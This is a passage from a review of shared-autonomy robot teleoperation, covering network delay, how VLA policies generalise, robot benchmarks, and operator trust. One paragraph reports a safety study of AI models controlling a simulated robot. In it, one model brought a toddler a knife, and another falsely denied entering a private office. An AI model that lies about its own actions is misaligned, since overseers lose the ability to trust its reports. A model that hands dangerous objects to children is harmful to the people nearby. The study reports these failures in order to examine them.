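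Plain teleoperation never failed on the real arm. When the connection dropped, the arm waited until it returned, and then the operator carried on. In this tabletop task with ducks, waiting out a short interruption worked better than handing over to a model that fails half the time. The case for TEAR would be stronger if interruptions lasted minutes or if the robot could not safely stop, but the researchers did not test either condition.

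People also supervised the real trials and sometimes overrode the switching. The network made 18 of the 22 switches in TEAR's ten runs, and people made the other four by hand, in two of the runs.

### A fixed share over 5G

Earlier systems had adjusted assistance to the connection. *Network-aware Shared Autonomy in Bilateral Teleoperation* (Chen, Michel and colleagues, 2024) varied the robot's autonomy according to measured delay and jitter. *Enhancing Shared Autonomy in Teleoperation under Network Delay* (Gülecyüz, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) weighed the operator's confidence, which delay reduces, against confidence in what the robot had learned. In a test with 12 people, the second method predicted the operator's intentions more accurately and improved performance.

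In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Assistance for Resilient Haptic Teleoperation over a 5G Network*, Kokkinis, Hernandez Herranz and Zhang (2026) used a simpler rule on a real mobile network. A trained operator steered a virtual spaceship with a device that pushes back against the hand. The course had gates to pass through and an invisible zone of "water" that slowed the ship and that the operator could detect only by feel. The game and a small policy trained by reinforcement learning ran on a server near the 5G equipment. The policy received only four numbers, the ship's velocity and the force on it, each in two directions, but received them without network delay.

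The game combined the two commands by

$$a_t = (1-\beta)\,a^{\text{operator}}_{t-\tau_t} + \beta\,a^{\text{policy}}_t, \qquad \beta = 0.5.$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the age of the operator's latest command. In the gripper example, a local policy that commanded a stop exactly above the cup would halve the speed at once, reducing the overshoot from 5 centimetres to 2.5. But β does not depend on $\tau_t$, so a command half a second old counts as much as a fresh one.

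The researchers congested the network with traffic to seven other devices and a simulated video stream. In a third condition, they kept the congestion but gave the game's data priority.

| Network | Median round trip | Slowest 5% of round trips | Time without help | Time with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncongested | 14.8 ms | Over 22 ms | 40.3 s | 33.5 s |
| Congested | 113.2 ms | Over 495 ms | 45.4 s | 36.1 s |
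| Congested, with priority | 15.7 ms | Over 22 ms | 39.5 s | 33.4 s |

Help also reduced the time spent in the water by about 40% in every condition. It saved 6.8 seconds on the uncongested network and 9.3 seconds on the congested one. Most of that 9.3 seconds therefore came from the policy's skill at avoiding water, and only about 2.5 seconds came from its resistance to delay.

Congestion also got worse during each run. As data queued up, the round-trip time grew by an average of 5.5 milliseconds every second, then fell again between runs. An operator who finishes sooner therefore avoids some of the delay. All 104 runs came from the same person, who knew when the help was on, so the results are weak evidence about other operators.

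### When the model has the wrong goal

TEAR tends to give the VLA control when the connection is bad. In the 5G system the policy's share stays the same, but the operator's half is more out of date when it arrives. In both systems, the operator is least able to notice and correct a wrong goal when the robot relies most on the local model. With a half-second delay, a gripper moving at 10 centimetres per second travels 5 centimetres towards the wrong cup before a correction reaches it, even if the operator reacts instantly. During an eight-second loss of commands it could travel 80 centimetres, far enough to pick up the wrong cup and put it away.

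Neither experiment tested this. All the ducks belonged on the plate, so the VLA could not choose a wrong one, and the spaceship had only one finish line. Zhang and colleagues also disturbed only the commands, not the operator's video, although a real network fault can affect both. The 5G policy, however, had trained on courses without gates, so the operator had to steer through them with half the control and, on the congested network, late information.

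TEAR's image scores offer little protection because they measure progress towards a goal the developers described in advance. If an operator decided to leave one duck on the table, a VLA that moved that duck to the plate would still score well.

A delayed picture can also look fine. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026), a study of robots that guide instruments through blood vessels, operators' median confidence stayed at 6 out of 7 as the delay increased. It fell to 3 when the researchers cut the bandwidth.

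Delay does not always make people less aware of what is happening. In *Evaluating Robotic Performative Autonomy in Collaborative Contexts Impacted by Latency*, Sousa Silva, Smith and colleagues analysed data from 76 people who played a game with a distant robot under delays of up to 30 seconds. The players kept track of the game equally well at every delay. But the information they needed was usually on a screen, and the questions used to test their awareness were about their supplies, not about what the robot was trying to do.

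One way around the problem is to settle the goal before the robot moves. In the lunar system of Dinc and colleagues, the operator can watch a simulation of a learned movement in a headset and adjust its start and end points before the robot performs it. The operator can still override the movement with the control device, and the faster the device moves, the more weight the robot gives the command. Because that correction arrives late, the preview is most useful for catching mistakes that are visible in the plan. The operator cannot tell from it that a part will slip after the robot picks it up.

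## How far the assistance carries over to new tasks, places, robots and operators

TEAR needed separate training for its simulated and real tests, and many of the other systems worked under similarly narrow conditions. The task, place, robot and operator could each change when someone uses such a system elsewhere.

A new task is one the developers did not train the robot to do, such as wiping a table when it has only practised putting things away. In a new scene, the task stays the same, but the objects look different or are in other places or another room. A new robot has different joints, grippers or cameras. A new operator may be slower, less practised or used to moving differently.

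A model can cope with one of these changes and fail at another. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, Toyota Research Institute) compares 89 VLAs trained on different mixtures of data. Adding images with text, or recordings from other kinds of robots, made the models better at unfamiliar tasks, following instructions, and coping with changed lighting, textures and camera positions. Neither addition made a significant difference on familiar tasks in familiar conditions, so a test limited to those would have missed the improvement. The unfamiliar tasks still used familiar objects and surroundings. Recordings from other robots helped the models control the team's own robot, but this does not show that the models could control a different one.

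### What the experiments varied

Two systems from April 2026 extend the range of conditions. *Adaptor* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which is from a different group than Casper, compares operators with different amounts of practice. *AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) uses shared autonomy outdoors. In the table, a dash marks tests that were not user studies.

| System | Tasks | Scenes | Robots | Participants | What a new task needs |
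|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casper | Shelf, toy and door tasks | Public building | One wheeled robot with two arms | 13 | A programmer adds any missing skill |
| SAPS | Simulated benchmarks, three real tasks | Tabletops, some with moved or swapped objects | Simulated arms, one real arm | 2 | Fine-tuning, unless the VLA already has the skill |
| Assistron | Tidying in five steps | Tabletop | One arm | 17 | A new spoken instruction, if the VLA can follow it |
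| ByteDance's hand model | Grasping objects | Cluttered scenes with familiar and new objects | One arm with a five-fingered hand | 1 | Recordings and fine-tuning for new finger movements |
| Residual Copilot | Nuts, gears and pegs | Tabletop assembly | One arm | 16 | A short recording, a simulation and a new network |
| ARMADA | Marbles, mug, mango and towel | Tabletops, with varied surroundings for the towel | Up to three robots at once | – | Demonstrations, a new policy and a new alarm threshold |
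| TEAR | Oranges or toy ducks onto a plate | Tabletop | One simulated arm, one real arm | – | Fine-tuning, new sentences for the image scores and examples of switching |
| Adaptor | Six tasks | One simulated and two real set-ups | Three two-armed robots | 11 | Demonstrations and training |
| AURA | Driving along pavements | 16 outdoor routes | One wheeled robot | – | New waypoints for another route |

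Assistron comes closest to testing new tasks, because its VLA had no extra training for the five steps and the participants made up their own instructions.

More of the experiments tested new scenes. ByteDance's robot grasped unfamiliar objects, ARMADA folded towels in surroundings it had not trained in, and SAPS worked with displaced objects.

Transfer between robots is almost untested. Adaptor ran on three robots, but each robot had its own two tasks, so the results do not show whether a model trained on one robot would work on another. Casper often guessed the wrong goal when Fu and colleagues ran it on a different robot with a different language model.

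Many operators in the user studies were new to the system, but most studies did not compare operators of different skill levels. The Residual Copilot's simulations suggest that such differences matter.

### Useful failures and harmful ones

A policy generalises to a new task if it can do the task alone. Its assistance can generalise even when the policy always fails alone, because the operator only has to do better or work less with the assistance than without it.

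A policy that succeeds less often on its own can still save an operator more time. In an invented example, an operator needs 20 seconds to steer the arm to an object and 5 more to grasp it. One policy always reaches the right object but never manages the grasp, so its success rate is zero, yet the operator steers for only 5 seconds instead of 25. A second policy succeeds half the time and otherwise goes to the wrong object. When it fails, the operator needs 10 seconds to pull the arm back and 25 to do the job by hand, which averages 17.5 seconds over all attempts.

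Assistron depends on its VLA's failures being of the first kind. The VLA achieved very little on its own, but operators had to steer a lot less with its help, except when it misjudged what to do next.

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes a more demanding example at a Siemens factory in Germany. Engineers adapted π0.5 to pick a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and push it into a cardboard package. For this one task, they recorded 2,535 episodes (about 10 hours of data), installed extra lights, and fixed the positions of the box and bin.

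The robot still succeeded less often than the engineers had hoped. In 65% of the failed attempts, some of the bag's contents remained on top of the product. The robot took several bags at once in 23%, did not fully insert the bag in 15%, and gripped the bag badly or missed it in 15%. Some attempts had more than one fault. An operator could probably fix many of these faults with a short push at the end. The engineers recommend letting a teleoperator take over during tests, mainly because the corrections would then start from mistakes the policy makes.

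General language models can also be better at finding an object than at handling it. The Chinese outlet 新智元 describes a simulated test, RoboColiseum, in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. Four general language models beat dedicated robot policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four were worse than the dedicated policy Paimon at manipulation such as opening doors and pouring. In one case, the robot found a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the instruction mentioned the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands. An operator could give such a hint in a few words.

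The software around the policy, such as ARMADA's failure detector, also has to work in the new setting. A new VLA could perform an unfamiliar task very well while the old detector kept calling the operator unnecessarily.

### How reliable generalist policies are

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) describes a network of evaluators at seven academic institutions who test policies on real robots, all using the same type of robot arm. Each evaluator chooses a task and a scene, runs two policies without knowing which is which, and records which did better. The first study compared seven policies in more than 600 such episodes.

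A statistical model combines the results into a ranking. In the basic version, known as the Bradley–Terry model, each policy i has a score $s_i$, and the probability that it beats policy j is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. The scores let the organisers compare two policies that never faced each other, as long as both faced some of the same rivals.

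*Assistron* gives π0.5 a success rate of 46.95%, based on 667 RoboArena runs up to 13 May 2026. The rate for π0, the predecessor of π0.5, was 35.25% over 1,125 runs. Chance alone could shift the π0.5 rate by about four percentage points either way. The choice of tasks matters more, because evaluators can choose harder ones as the policies improve.

In June 2026 RoboArena's maintainers found signs of cheating. *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* (Pertsch, 2026) describes the evidence and changes to protect the benchmark. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams that had volunteered to assess policies often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. The leaderboard now marks entries that have few comparisons.

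In *AnyRank* (2026), a ranking of 15 RoboArena policies from October puts Dream-Zero first, with a score of 1.228 ± 0.309 from 58 comparisons. In the basic model, a policy that led another by 0.309 would win about 58% of the time, so the margin of error could hide a noticeable difference between policies.

RoboDojo, a newer benchmark, is much harder. Its simulated part has 42 tasks, including some that require precision, memory or many steps. *XPolicyLab* (2026) reports that on 4 August 2026 the best policy on the benchmark's leaderboard completed 14.88% of attempts and π0.5 completed 6.91%. A month later, *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026) reported 35.67% for a system that had no training for the tasks and in which a vision-language model issues the commands. A single demonstration per task raised this to 47.17%. The robot needed many attempts to correct itself,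 and success with one demonstration was 31.2% with 60 commands instead of 240.

Progress has since accelerated. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five benchmarks. In August, the best policy completed 25% of the tasks at least four times out of five, and by late November that share had risen to 43%. General language models now hold the top two places in the company's index, ahead of every model built specifically for robots.

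On RoboDojo's real robots, the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks. Including failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115, or about 3 minutes and $11.50 per attempt. That may be acceptable for work that can wait, but an operator who has asked for a cup would probably rather steer the arm.

### A car plant, a simulated humanoid and an unfamiliar kitchen

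Google DeepMind announced its most capable VLA in November 2026, according to *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). According to the Chinese news report *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026), it succeeded 93% of the time at closing a toolbox, up from 0% for an earlier model, and 75% of the time at taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, up from 29%. Success at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan rose from 0% to 52%, so the new model still failed at this task almost half the time.

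The company also tested the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets from bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), another Chinese report, gives a success rate of 96% but says DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials or how long the task took.

For teleoperation, the robot's usefulness depends largely on whether success is counted by the bracket or by the container. A robot that moves 120 brackets an hour would make about five mistakes in that time. An operator who needed 30 seconds to correct each one would be busy 4% of the time and could look after several robots. But only 44% of containers with 20 brackets would be completely right. The trial also had no operator, so it does not show whether the robot would notice its mistakes or whether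 a person could correct them remotely.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a simulated test of how well general language models handle changes of scene. The models wrote code to control a humanoid with 29 joints and two three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only its notes and code. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and task details.

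OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. All the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and they put no laundry in the washing machine.

The 61% average is therefore a poor guide to when such a robot needs a person. Astra needed no help with the piano, but someone would have had to help with the dishes and laundry almost every time. The models worked alone, so the test does not show how much an operator could improve the results. A model was able to adapt to a new scene by keeping notes instead of being retrained, which would suit an assistant that has to learn its way around one person's home.

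In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid at Stanford worked in a real kitchen that it had not seen before. The robot first explored the room, and a language model used the images, laser scans and positions from this tour to build a 3D copy. The model then chose from a library of skills, such as walking, grasping, placing and opening drawers, and checked the result of each. In the demonstrations, the robot gathered coffee bags, threw away spoiled cartons and fetched medicine from a drawer that was out of view when the request came.

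HomeBody resembles Casper but adds a memory of the room, so a person can ask for something that neither the person nor the robot can currently see. That would help an operator whose only view is a narrow camera image. The demonstrations show that the method can work in a new kitchen without new policy training, but not how often it does. As with Casper, jobs that need skills outside the library would require more engineering.

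### Adaptor and operators with little practice

None of these three tests involved different operators. Adaptor addresses differences between operators. An operator uses a headset and hand controllers to show the robot a rough or partial movement. A VLA infers the goal from this movement, the camera images and an instruction, then carries out the task alone.

One person might move smoothly to a pen while another wobbles and overshoots. To imitate this variety in training, Liu and colleagues add random deviations to expert recordings. The model receives the altered movement but must produce the expert's original actions, so it learns to ignore the deviations. The researchers also cut off the ends of the recordings at random, so the model learns to recognise a goal from an incomplete movement.

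Before the model uses a movement, the system reduces it to a few keyframes. It looks for the smallest set of points that, joined by straight lines, stays close to the original path. If ξ is the original path and $\hat\xi$ the simplified one, the condition is

$$\max_{x\in\xi}\;\min_{\hat x\in\hat\xi}\;\ell(x,\hat x)\le\eta,$$

where ℓ is the distance between two points and η the permitted error. Suppose the hand moves 30 centimetres to the right, then 20 centimetres down. Three points describe this exactly. A direct line from start to end would miss the corner by 16.6 centimetres, so with an η of 1 centimetre the system keeps the corner but discards a tremor of 2 millimetres. Too much or too little simplification lowered the success rate, as did too much or too little added noise.

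Eleven people used Adaptor, plain teleoperation and HAJL, an older assistant that refines the operator's commands with a diffusion model.

| Task | Success, teleoperation | Success, HAJL | Success, Adaptor | Operator's time, teleoperation | Operator's time, Adaptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg (simulated) | 33.3% | 41.8% | 67.3% | 38.8 s | 17.9 s |
| Pass a cube between arms (simulated) | 63.6% | 84.6% | 91.5% | 24.2 s | 11.9 s |
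| Uncap a pen | 45.1% | 60.8% | 89.4% | 20.4 s | 10.4 s |
| Fold a shirt | 38.0% | 47.2% | 76.1% | 23.5 s | 11.6 s |
| Put pens in a holder | 42.9% | 59.9% | 90.3% | 31.2 s | 17.5 s |
| Stack cubes | 55.6% | 69.5% | 86.1% | 16.1 s | 10.3 s |

Adaptor had the highest success rate and needed the least input in every task. The times exclude the period when the robot works alone, so they do not show whether the whole job took less time. Participants also rated Adaptor higher than the alternatives on nine of ten questions. The exception was perceived safety, and the researchers attribute this to the lack of a way to intervene once the robot had started.

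To vary the operators' skill, the researchers randomly gave them 30, 60 or 120 minutes of practice.

| Method | Success after 30 minutes | After 60 minutes | After 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 38.4% | 62.2% | 82.5% |
| HAJL | 48.8% | 71.3% | 87.0% |
| Adaptor | 83.2% | 89.9% | 94.5% |

People with half an hour of practice did about as well with Adaptor as people with two hours of practice did without it, which saves employers a lot of training time.

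The paper describes Adaptor's results as consistent across operators because their standard deviation was 5.69, compared with 22.08 for teleoperation. But each figure is the standard deviation of three averages, one for each amount of practice, so it doesn't measure differences between people with the same amount of practice. Practice also still mattered with Adaptor, since going from 30 to 120 minutes cut the failure rate by about two thirds, from 16.8% to 5.5%, almost the same proportion as with teleoperation.

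The two sets of results are also hard to reconcile. Adaptor's average over the six tasks is 83.4%, almost exactly the figure for the least-practised group, even though the other groups did better. The second comparison may come from a different mix of trials. It is good evidence that the assistance helps beginners, but its exact percentages deserve some caution. Every operator had at least 30 minutes of practice, however, and Liu and colleagues warn that the model can still misread untrained people's movements.

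### AURA on the pavement

Delivery robots often depend on remote workers to steer them or watch them closely. AURA drives by itself between widely spaced GPS waypoints. If it meets something it cannot handle, the operator types an instruction, draws a path on the camera image or gives an arrow for speed and direction, and the model steers accordingly.

Ma and colleagues trained the system partly on 50 hours of recordings from people driving a wheeled robot along pavements. A vision-language model processes the images and the operator's instruction, and a diffusion model turns the result into a route. The system supplies a drawn instruction as both an image of the line and the coordinates of points along it, to help the model relate the drawing to the scene. With only the coordinates, instructions that were four seconds old led to worse routes than no instruction at all, but with both, older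 instructions remained useful. This helps on a slow network, where a drawn path can still be right after a joystick command is out of date.

The team tested four systems on 16 routes totalling about 2.8 kilometres. People supervised the robot and intervened for safety, so it completed every route.

| System | Time under human control | Distance off track | Valid share of autonomous time |
|---|---|---|---|
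| AURA | 1.73% | 10.5% | 89.3% |
| NoMaD | 9.74% | 11.3% | 89.0% |
| CityWalker | 14.56% | 20.0% | 80.3% |
| Gemini | 16.9% | 32.0% | 63.2% |

AURA needed much less human control than NoMaD, although it stayed on track only slightly better. The paper reports 17 emergency interventions per 100 metres, or about one every six metres. These took up 1.73% of the time, so at a walking pace of a metre per second, each would have lasted only about a tenth of a second. The count may therefore refer to single control signals instead of separate takeovers, which makes it hard to estimate how often an operator would have to respond.

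In another test, on recorded video with deliberately inaccurate waypoints, instructions made takeovers 44% less frequent. A program decided when a takeover was necessary, and the researchers assumed each lasted two seconds. The test did not measure how long a person takes to notice a problem and draw a path.

Driving is also simpler than manipulation in that a robot can often stop on the pavement and wait when the right action is uncertain, whereas a robot holding a full cup may not be able to let go. AURA shows that shared autonomy can work on outdoor routes, but not that the same model could control an arm.

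### Do weaker operators gain more?

In the *Assistron* study, people who were slower with the joystick tended to save more time when the VLA helped (the correlation between joystick time and time saved was 0.762). *Assistron* concludes that less skilled operators benefit substantially more.

Part of this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose everyone takes 300 seconds on average with either method, and luck changes each run by up to 40 seconds. Someone unlucky with the joystick might take 340 seconds, then probably about 300 with Assistron. That person seems to have saved 40 seconds, even though Assistron made no difference.

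The calculation makes the problem worse because joystick time appears on both sides. Let J be a person's time with the joystick and A the time with Assistron, so the saving is J − A. If the two times vary by the same amount and have a correlation of ρ, the correlation between J and J − A is

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Even if J and A were unrelated, r would be 0.71. With 17 participants, the uncertainty range around the observed 0.762 is roughly 0.44 to 0.91, so the result is compatible with no relation between J and A.

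In reality, someone who is good with a joystick probably does well with both methods. If ρ is 0.5, the formula gives only 0.5. To reach 0.762, Assistron would have to reduce the spread between operators by about a third, which would be a real benefit for slower operators. A better test would measure skill in one joystick session and the time saved in a separate session.

Adaptor's experiment avoids most of this problem because the researchers assigned practice time at random, before measuring performance. Compared with teleoperation, Adaptor raised success by 45 percentage points for operators given 30 minutes of practice and by 12 points for those given two hours. Part of that difference arises because the more practised operators already succeeded 82.5% of the time without Adaptor and had less room to improve. In simulations, the Residual Copilot similarly helped weak artificial operators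 but slightly hindered an expert one at inserting pegs. Weaker operators therefore probably gain more from assistance, but the correlation from Assistron adds little to the evidence.

### Would better policies make the assistance unnecessary?

The best robot policies have improved faster since September 2026 than in the preceding year. Playground calculates that at this pace, the best model would complete about nine in ten of RoboDojo's hardest real tasks within a year, at about $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter. An operator adds little to a policy that almost always succeeds, and can make it worse by interfering.

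Rare failures are one reason to keep a person available. A robot that succeeds in 99.9% of its actions still fails about once a day if it performs 1,000 actions a day, and some failures are serious. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in control of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always safe when they only had to describe what they would do, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled the robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had.

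The researchers designed these situations to provoke failures, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use. They do show why an operator may need the camera images as well as what the robot reports. But rare failures favor a system like ARMADA, in which the robot works alone and calls for help, over one that mixes a person's commands into every movement. As policies improve, continuous assistance will probably become unnecessary for many routine jobs.

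The operator's unstated goals are another reason. Even a skilful robot cannot tell from an image which of two identical cups someone wants. Better models can reduce this problem by remembering past requests or asking a question, and HomeBody's robot found the medicine from an incomplete request. Some goals are still easier to show than to describe. In AURA's tests on recorded drives, an arrow led to more accurate routes than a typed instruction. That is partly because the researchers took the arrow from the recorded movement, but a real operator's arrow would also give a direction and speed that "go around the group" leaves out. Someone who adjusts a picture on a wall until it looks right cannot describe the final position in advance, because they do not know it yet.

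Some people also want to control the robot themselves, even when the policy is more reliable. A few participants in the VOSA study always preferred plain teleoperation. For someone who cannot move their own arms, steering a robot arm to a glass may be worth the extra time. The user studies for Adaptor, Casper and Assistron included nobody with a motor impairment, so they cannot be used to estimate how many such people would make that choice.

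## Whether operators trust the assistance, and whether they should

Researchers also ask participants how much they trusted an assistant and which system they preferred, because success rates don't measure whether people want a robot's help. People trusted Casper more than manual control, but they trusted Assistron less than manual control, and an expert who tried SAPS preferred to steer without it.

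### Trust, reliance and the sense of agency

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on how people work with autopilots, factory controllers and other automatic systems. They define trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach their goals in a situation that is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. Reliance is the behavior that follows, which in teleoperation means letting the model act.

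Trust affects whether operators rely on an assistant, but so do other factors. An operator who trusts it may still steer by hand because switching it on takes too long, and one who distrusts it may keep using it because they are too busy to take over. Reliance also depends on self-confidence, since operators who doubt their own steering have more reason to accept help.

Trust is calibrated if it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's abilities, and distrust falls short of them. Lee and See use "misuse" for relying on automation inappropriately, and "disuse" for rejecting automation that would have helped.

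An operator can be right about a system on average and still trust it at the wrong times. In an invented example, a robot succeeds in 90% of grasps but only 30% of attempts to sweep up crumbs. An operator who expects 60% on both tasks has the average right, but will interfere with good grasps and won't step in often enough when the robot sweeps. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large differences in ability produce only small differences in trust.

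The sense of agency is a person's experience of controlling their surroundings. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, found that people performed better when a robot had more autonomy, but felt less in control. They note that designers of assistive robots often optimise for success and mental effort rather than the sense of agency. A person can trust a robot completely and still dislike having so little influence over the result.

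### What the participants reported

In the Casper study, participants rated the system significantly higher than plain teleoperation and both older assistants on every applicable satisfaction question, including trust. Liu and colleagues attribute the older assistants' low trust scores to their frequent wrong guesses. One participant asked about RBII, "Would it accelerate towards me and hit me?" Another said that Casper never misunderstood them or made a mistake. That may have been true of this person's own attempts. Across the study, though, about one in nine attempts with Casper failed, so trust based on a single good session can easily be too high.

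*Assistron* reports the opposite result for trust. Participants found the system easier than the joystick and were more willing to use it again, but they gave it significantly lower scores for "Trust" and "Wanted". "Wanted" presumably refers to whether the robot did what the participant wanted. The team concludes that Assistron improved ease and efficiency but somewhat reduced trust and direct control.

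Besides the two practised operators, Zhou and colleagues tested SAPS with 14 able-bodied people and one man with quadriplegia. Thirteen of the able-bodied participants used a real arm as well as a simulator. They watched the arm through a webcam while they stacked cups and took a pen out of a cup. Participants did not know which method was active. The table gives the results for the real arm, with workload on the NASA-TLX scale from 0 to 100.

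| Method | Workload, able-bodied group | Able-bodied people who ranked it first | Workload, man with quadriplegia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 53.8 | 0 of 13 | 27.5 |
| Takeover | 36.2 | 6 of 13 | 36.7 |
| Equal blending | 38.5 | 4 of 13 | 44.2 |
| Cosine rule | 41.2 | 3 of 13 | 40.0 |

The man with quadriplegia had injured his spinal cord 20 years earlier. He took part at home and moved large joysticks with his shoulders. He gave himself the highest possible rating for experience with both joysticks and robots. The workload he reported with SAPS averaged 40, close to the other participants' 39, but he found plain teleoperation about half as demanding as they did.

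He ranked teleoperation first, although SAPS cut his average time on the real arm by 15.5% without changing his success rate. He also ranked it first in the simulator, where he reported a higher workload for teleoperation (39.2) than for takeover (25.0) or the cosine rule (28.3), so low workload cannot fully explain his choice. SAPS improved both his success rate and his speed in the simulator.

According to Zhou and colleagues, Gopinath and colleagues (2017) studied 17 people, four of whom had spinal cord injuries, and found that some preferred to keep control rather than get the best performance.

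### Why the answers might differ

One likely reason is how well people did without assistance. The next table lists the studies in order of how often manual control succeeded, with the SAPS expert last because he did equally well with and without assistance.

| Study | Success by hand | Success with assistance | Participants' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPS, 13 people, real arm | 34.5% | 64.3% to 77.4% | None ranked teleoperation first |
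| Casper, 13 people | 76.4% | 88.9% | Trusted Casper more |
| Assistron, 17 people | 96.3% (partial credit) | 91.3% (partial credit) | Trusted the joystick more |
| SAPS, one expert, real arm | Same as with assistance | Same as by hand | Ranked teleoperation first |

People generally favoured the assistance where it improved their results and manual control where it did not. If this pattern holds, their preferences were sensible and the studies conflict less than they seem to. But four cases cannot establish it, because the robots, tasks and questions all differed. The expert's choice in the simulator also does not fit the pattern, since SAPS did improve his results.

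Expertise is another possible reason, and Zhou and colleagues suggest it explains the expert's low workload in teleoperation. Someone who has steered robot arms for years has little to gain from help and may notice every unwanted movement. But Assistron's participants were beginners, and they also trusted the joystick more. Those who were slowest with the joystick reported the largest drop in frustration when they switched to Assistron. This fits the idea that beginners value help more, but it does not show that they trust it.

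The systems also differ in whether they ask before acting. Casper waits for the operator to accept each step, whereas the models in Assistron and SAPS start moving the robot without asking. Asking before each step could protect the operator's sense of agency even if the robot then does the whole step alone, because the operator has decided that it should happen. This is conjecture, and testing it would require comparing the same assistant with and without the question, which none of these three studies did.

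Blinding may have put SAPS at a disadvantage. It prevents people from favouring a method because of its name, but it also makes calibrated trust harder to develop. The expert had no training with SAPS and did not know which rule was active, so the same push on the stick could have a different effect from one block of trials to the next. An operator at work would know which system was running and have time to learn how it behaves.

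Better performance does not always raise trust. In the test of help requests with the Spot robot, people explored more ground with the learned alerts, but their trust did not differ significantly.

### An average does not say when to step in

If people succeed in 76% of attempts alone and 89% with an assistant's help, an employer has a good reason to install the assistant. But an operator has to decide from moment to moment whether to let the model continue, and the average success rate doesn't show which attempts will fail.

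Suppose a model succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts, and an operator who takes over succeeds 70% of the time. An alarm catches 80% of the model's failures and also sounds in 20% of the attempts that would have succeeded, which is close to the accuracy of ARMADA's detector on the mug task. (The other numbers are invented.)

| What the operator does | Interventions | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
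| Steers every time | 100 | 70 |
| Steps in 20 times at random | 20 | 78 |
| Never steps in | 0 | 80 |
| Steps in whenever the alarm sounds | 32 | 86 |
| Steps in exactly when the model would fail | 20 | 94 |

Twenty interventions can result in 78 or 94 successes, depending on when the operator makes them. An operator who knows only the average would have reason never to step in, and would get 14 fewer successes than a well-informed operator could. The average also counts all failures equally, although spilling a glass of water is less serious than bringing someone the wrong pills.

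The table also shows why a low share of human control is a poor measure of trust. To judge whether operators rely on a model appropriately, researchers need to know how often operators stepped in when the model was about to fail and how often they interrupted it when it was about to succeed. The papers on Casper, Assistron and SAPS do not break down interventions this way. Assistron itself requests many of the interventions, so joystick use with that system is not a sign of distrust.

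A supporter of the argument could reply that the model should give operators an estimate of its confidence, so they can rely on it when confidence is high and watch it closely when confidence is low. Whether this works depends largely on how accurately a robot model can estimate its own uncertainty.

### What a VLA's uncertainty can reveal

Some VLAs produce actions as tokens and assign a probability to each possible token. A common measure of their uncertainty is entropy,

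$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of option i. If the model gives "left" and "right" 50% each, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two options. If it gives "left" 99%, the entropy is 0.08 bits.

A robot can succeed when its model's entropy is high and fail when it is low. If a bottle stands in front of the hand and both ways around it are clear, a model split evenly between them has high entropy but will succeed either way. A model that has memorised a movement, like those that reached for an absent object in LIBERO-PRO, can have low entropy even when the movement is wrong.

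Models that use flow matching, such as π0.5, do not provide a probability for each action. A program can instead generate several action chunks from different starting noise and measure how far apart they are. Like a probability, this measure can mislead, because the chunks will be far apart when there are two good routes and close together when the model repeats one memorised mistake.

Besides triggers based on a VLA's tokens, Hagenow and colleagues describe measures for diffusion policies that use entropy or the training loss. Some are meant to detect unfamiliar situations, and others to detect a choice between several actions. If the robot cannot tell which of two cups the operator wants, a short answer is enough, but if it has never seen anything like the scene, the operator may have to take over. The survey suggests building calibrated confidence and a way to ask for help into future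 robot models, rather than adding them afterwards.

Casper's vote estimates confidence in the operator's goal, but not in the movements that follow. Liu and colleagues want to improve this estimate with conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of options containing the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the set contains only the pot, the robot can offer to pour the pasta into it. If it contains the pot and a bowl, the robot should wait or ask. The basic guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the ones used to set up the method, and it is an average across those situations. The sets may contain the right option 90% of the time overall, but far less often in an unusual kitchen.

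A good estimate of how well a robot will do helps only if people use it. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka et al., 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which robots gave such estimates and beginners ignored them.

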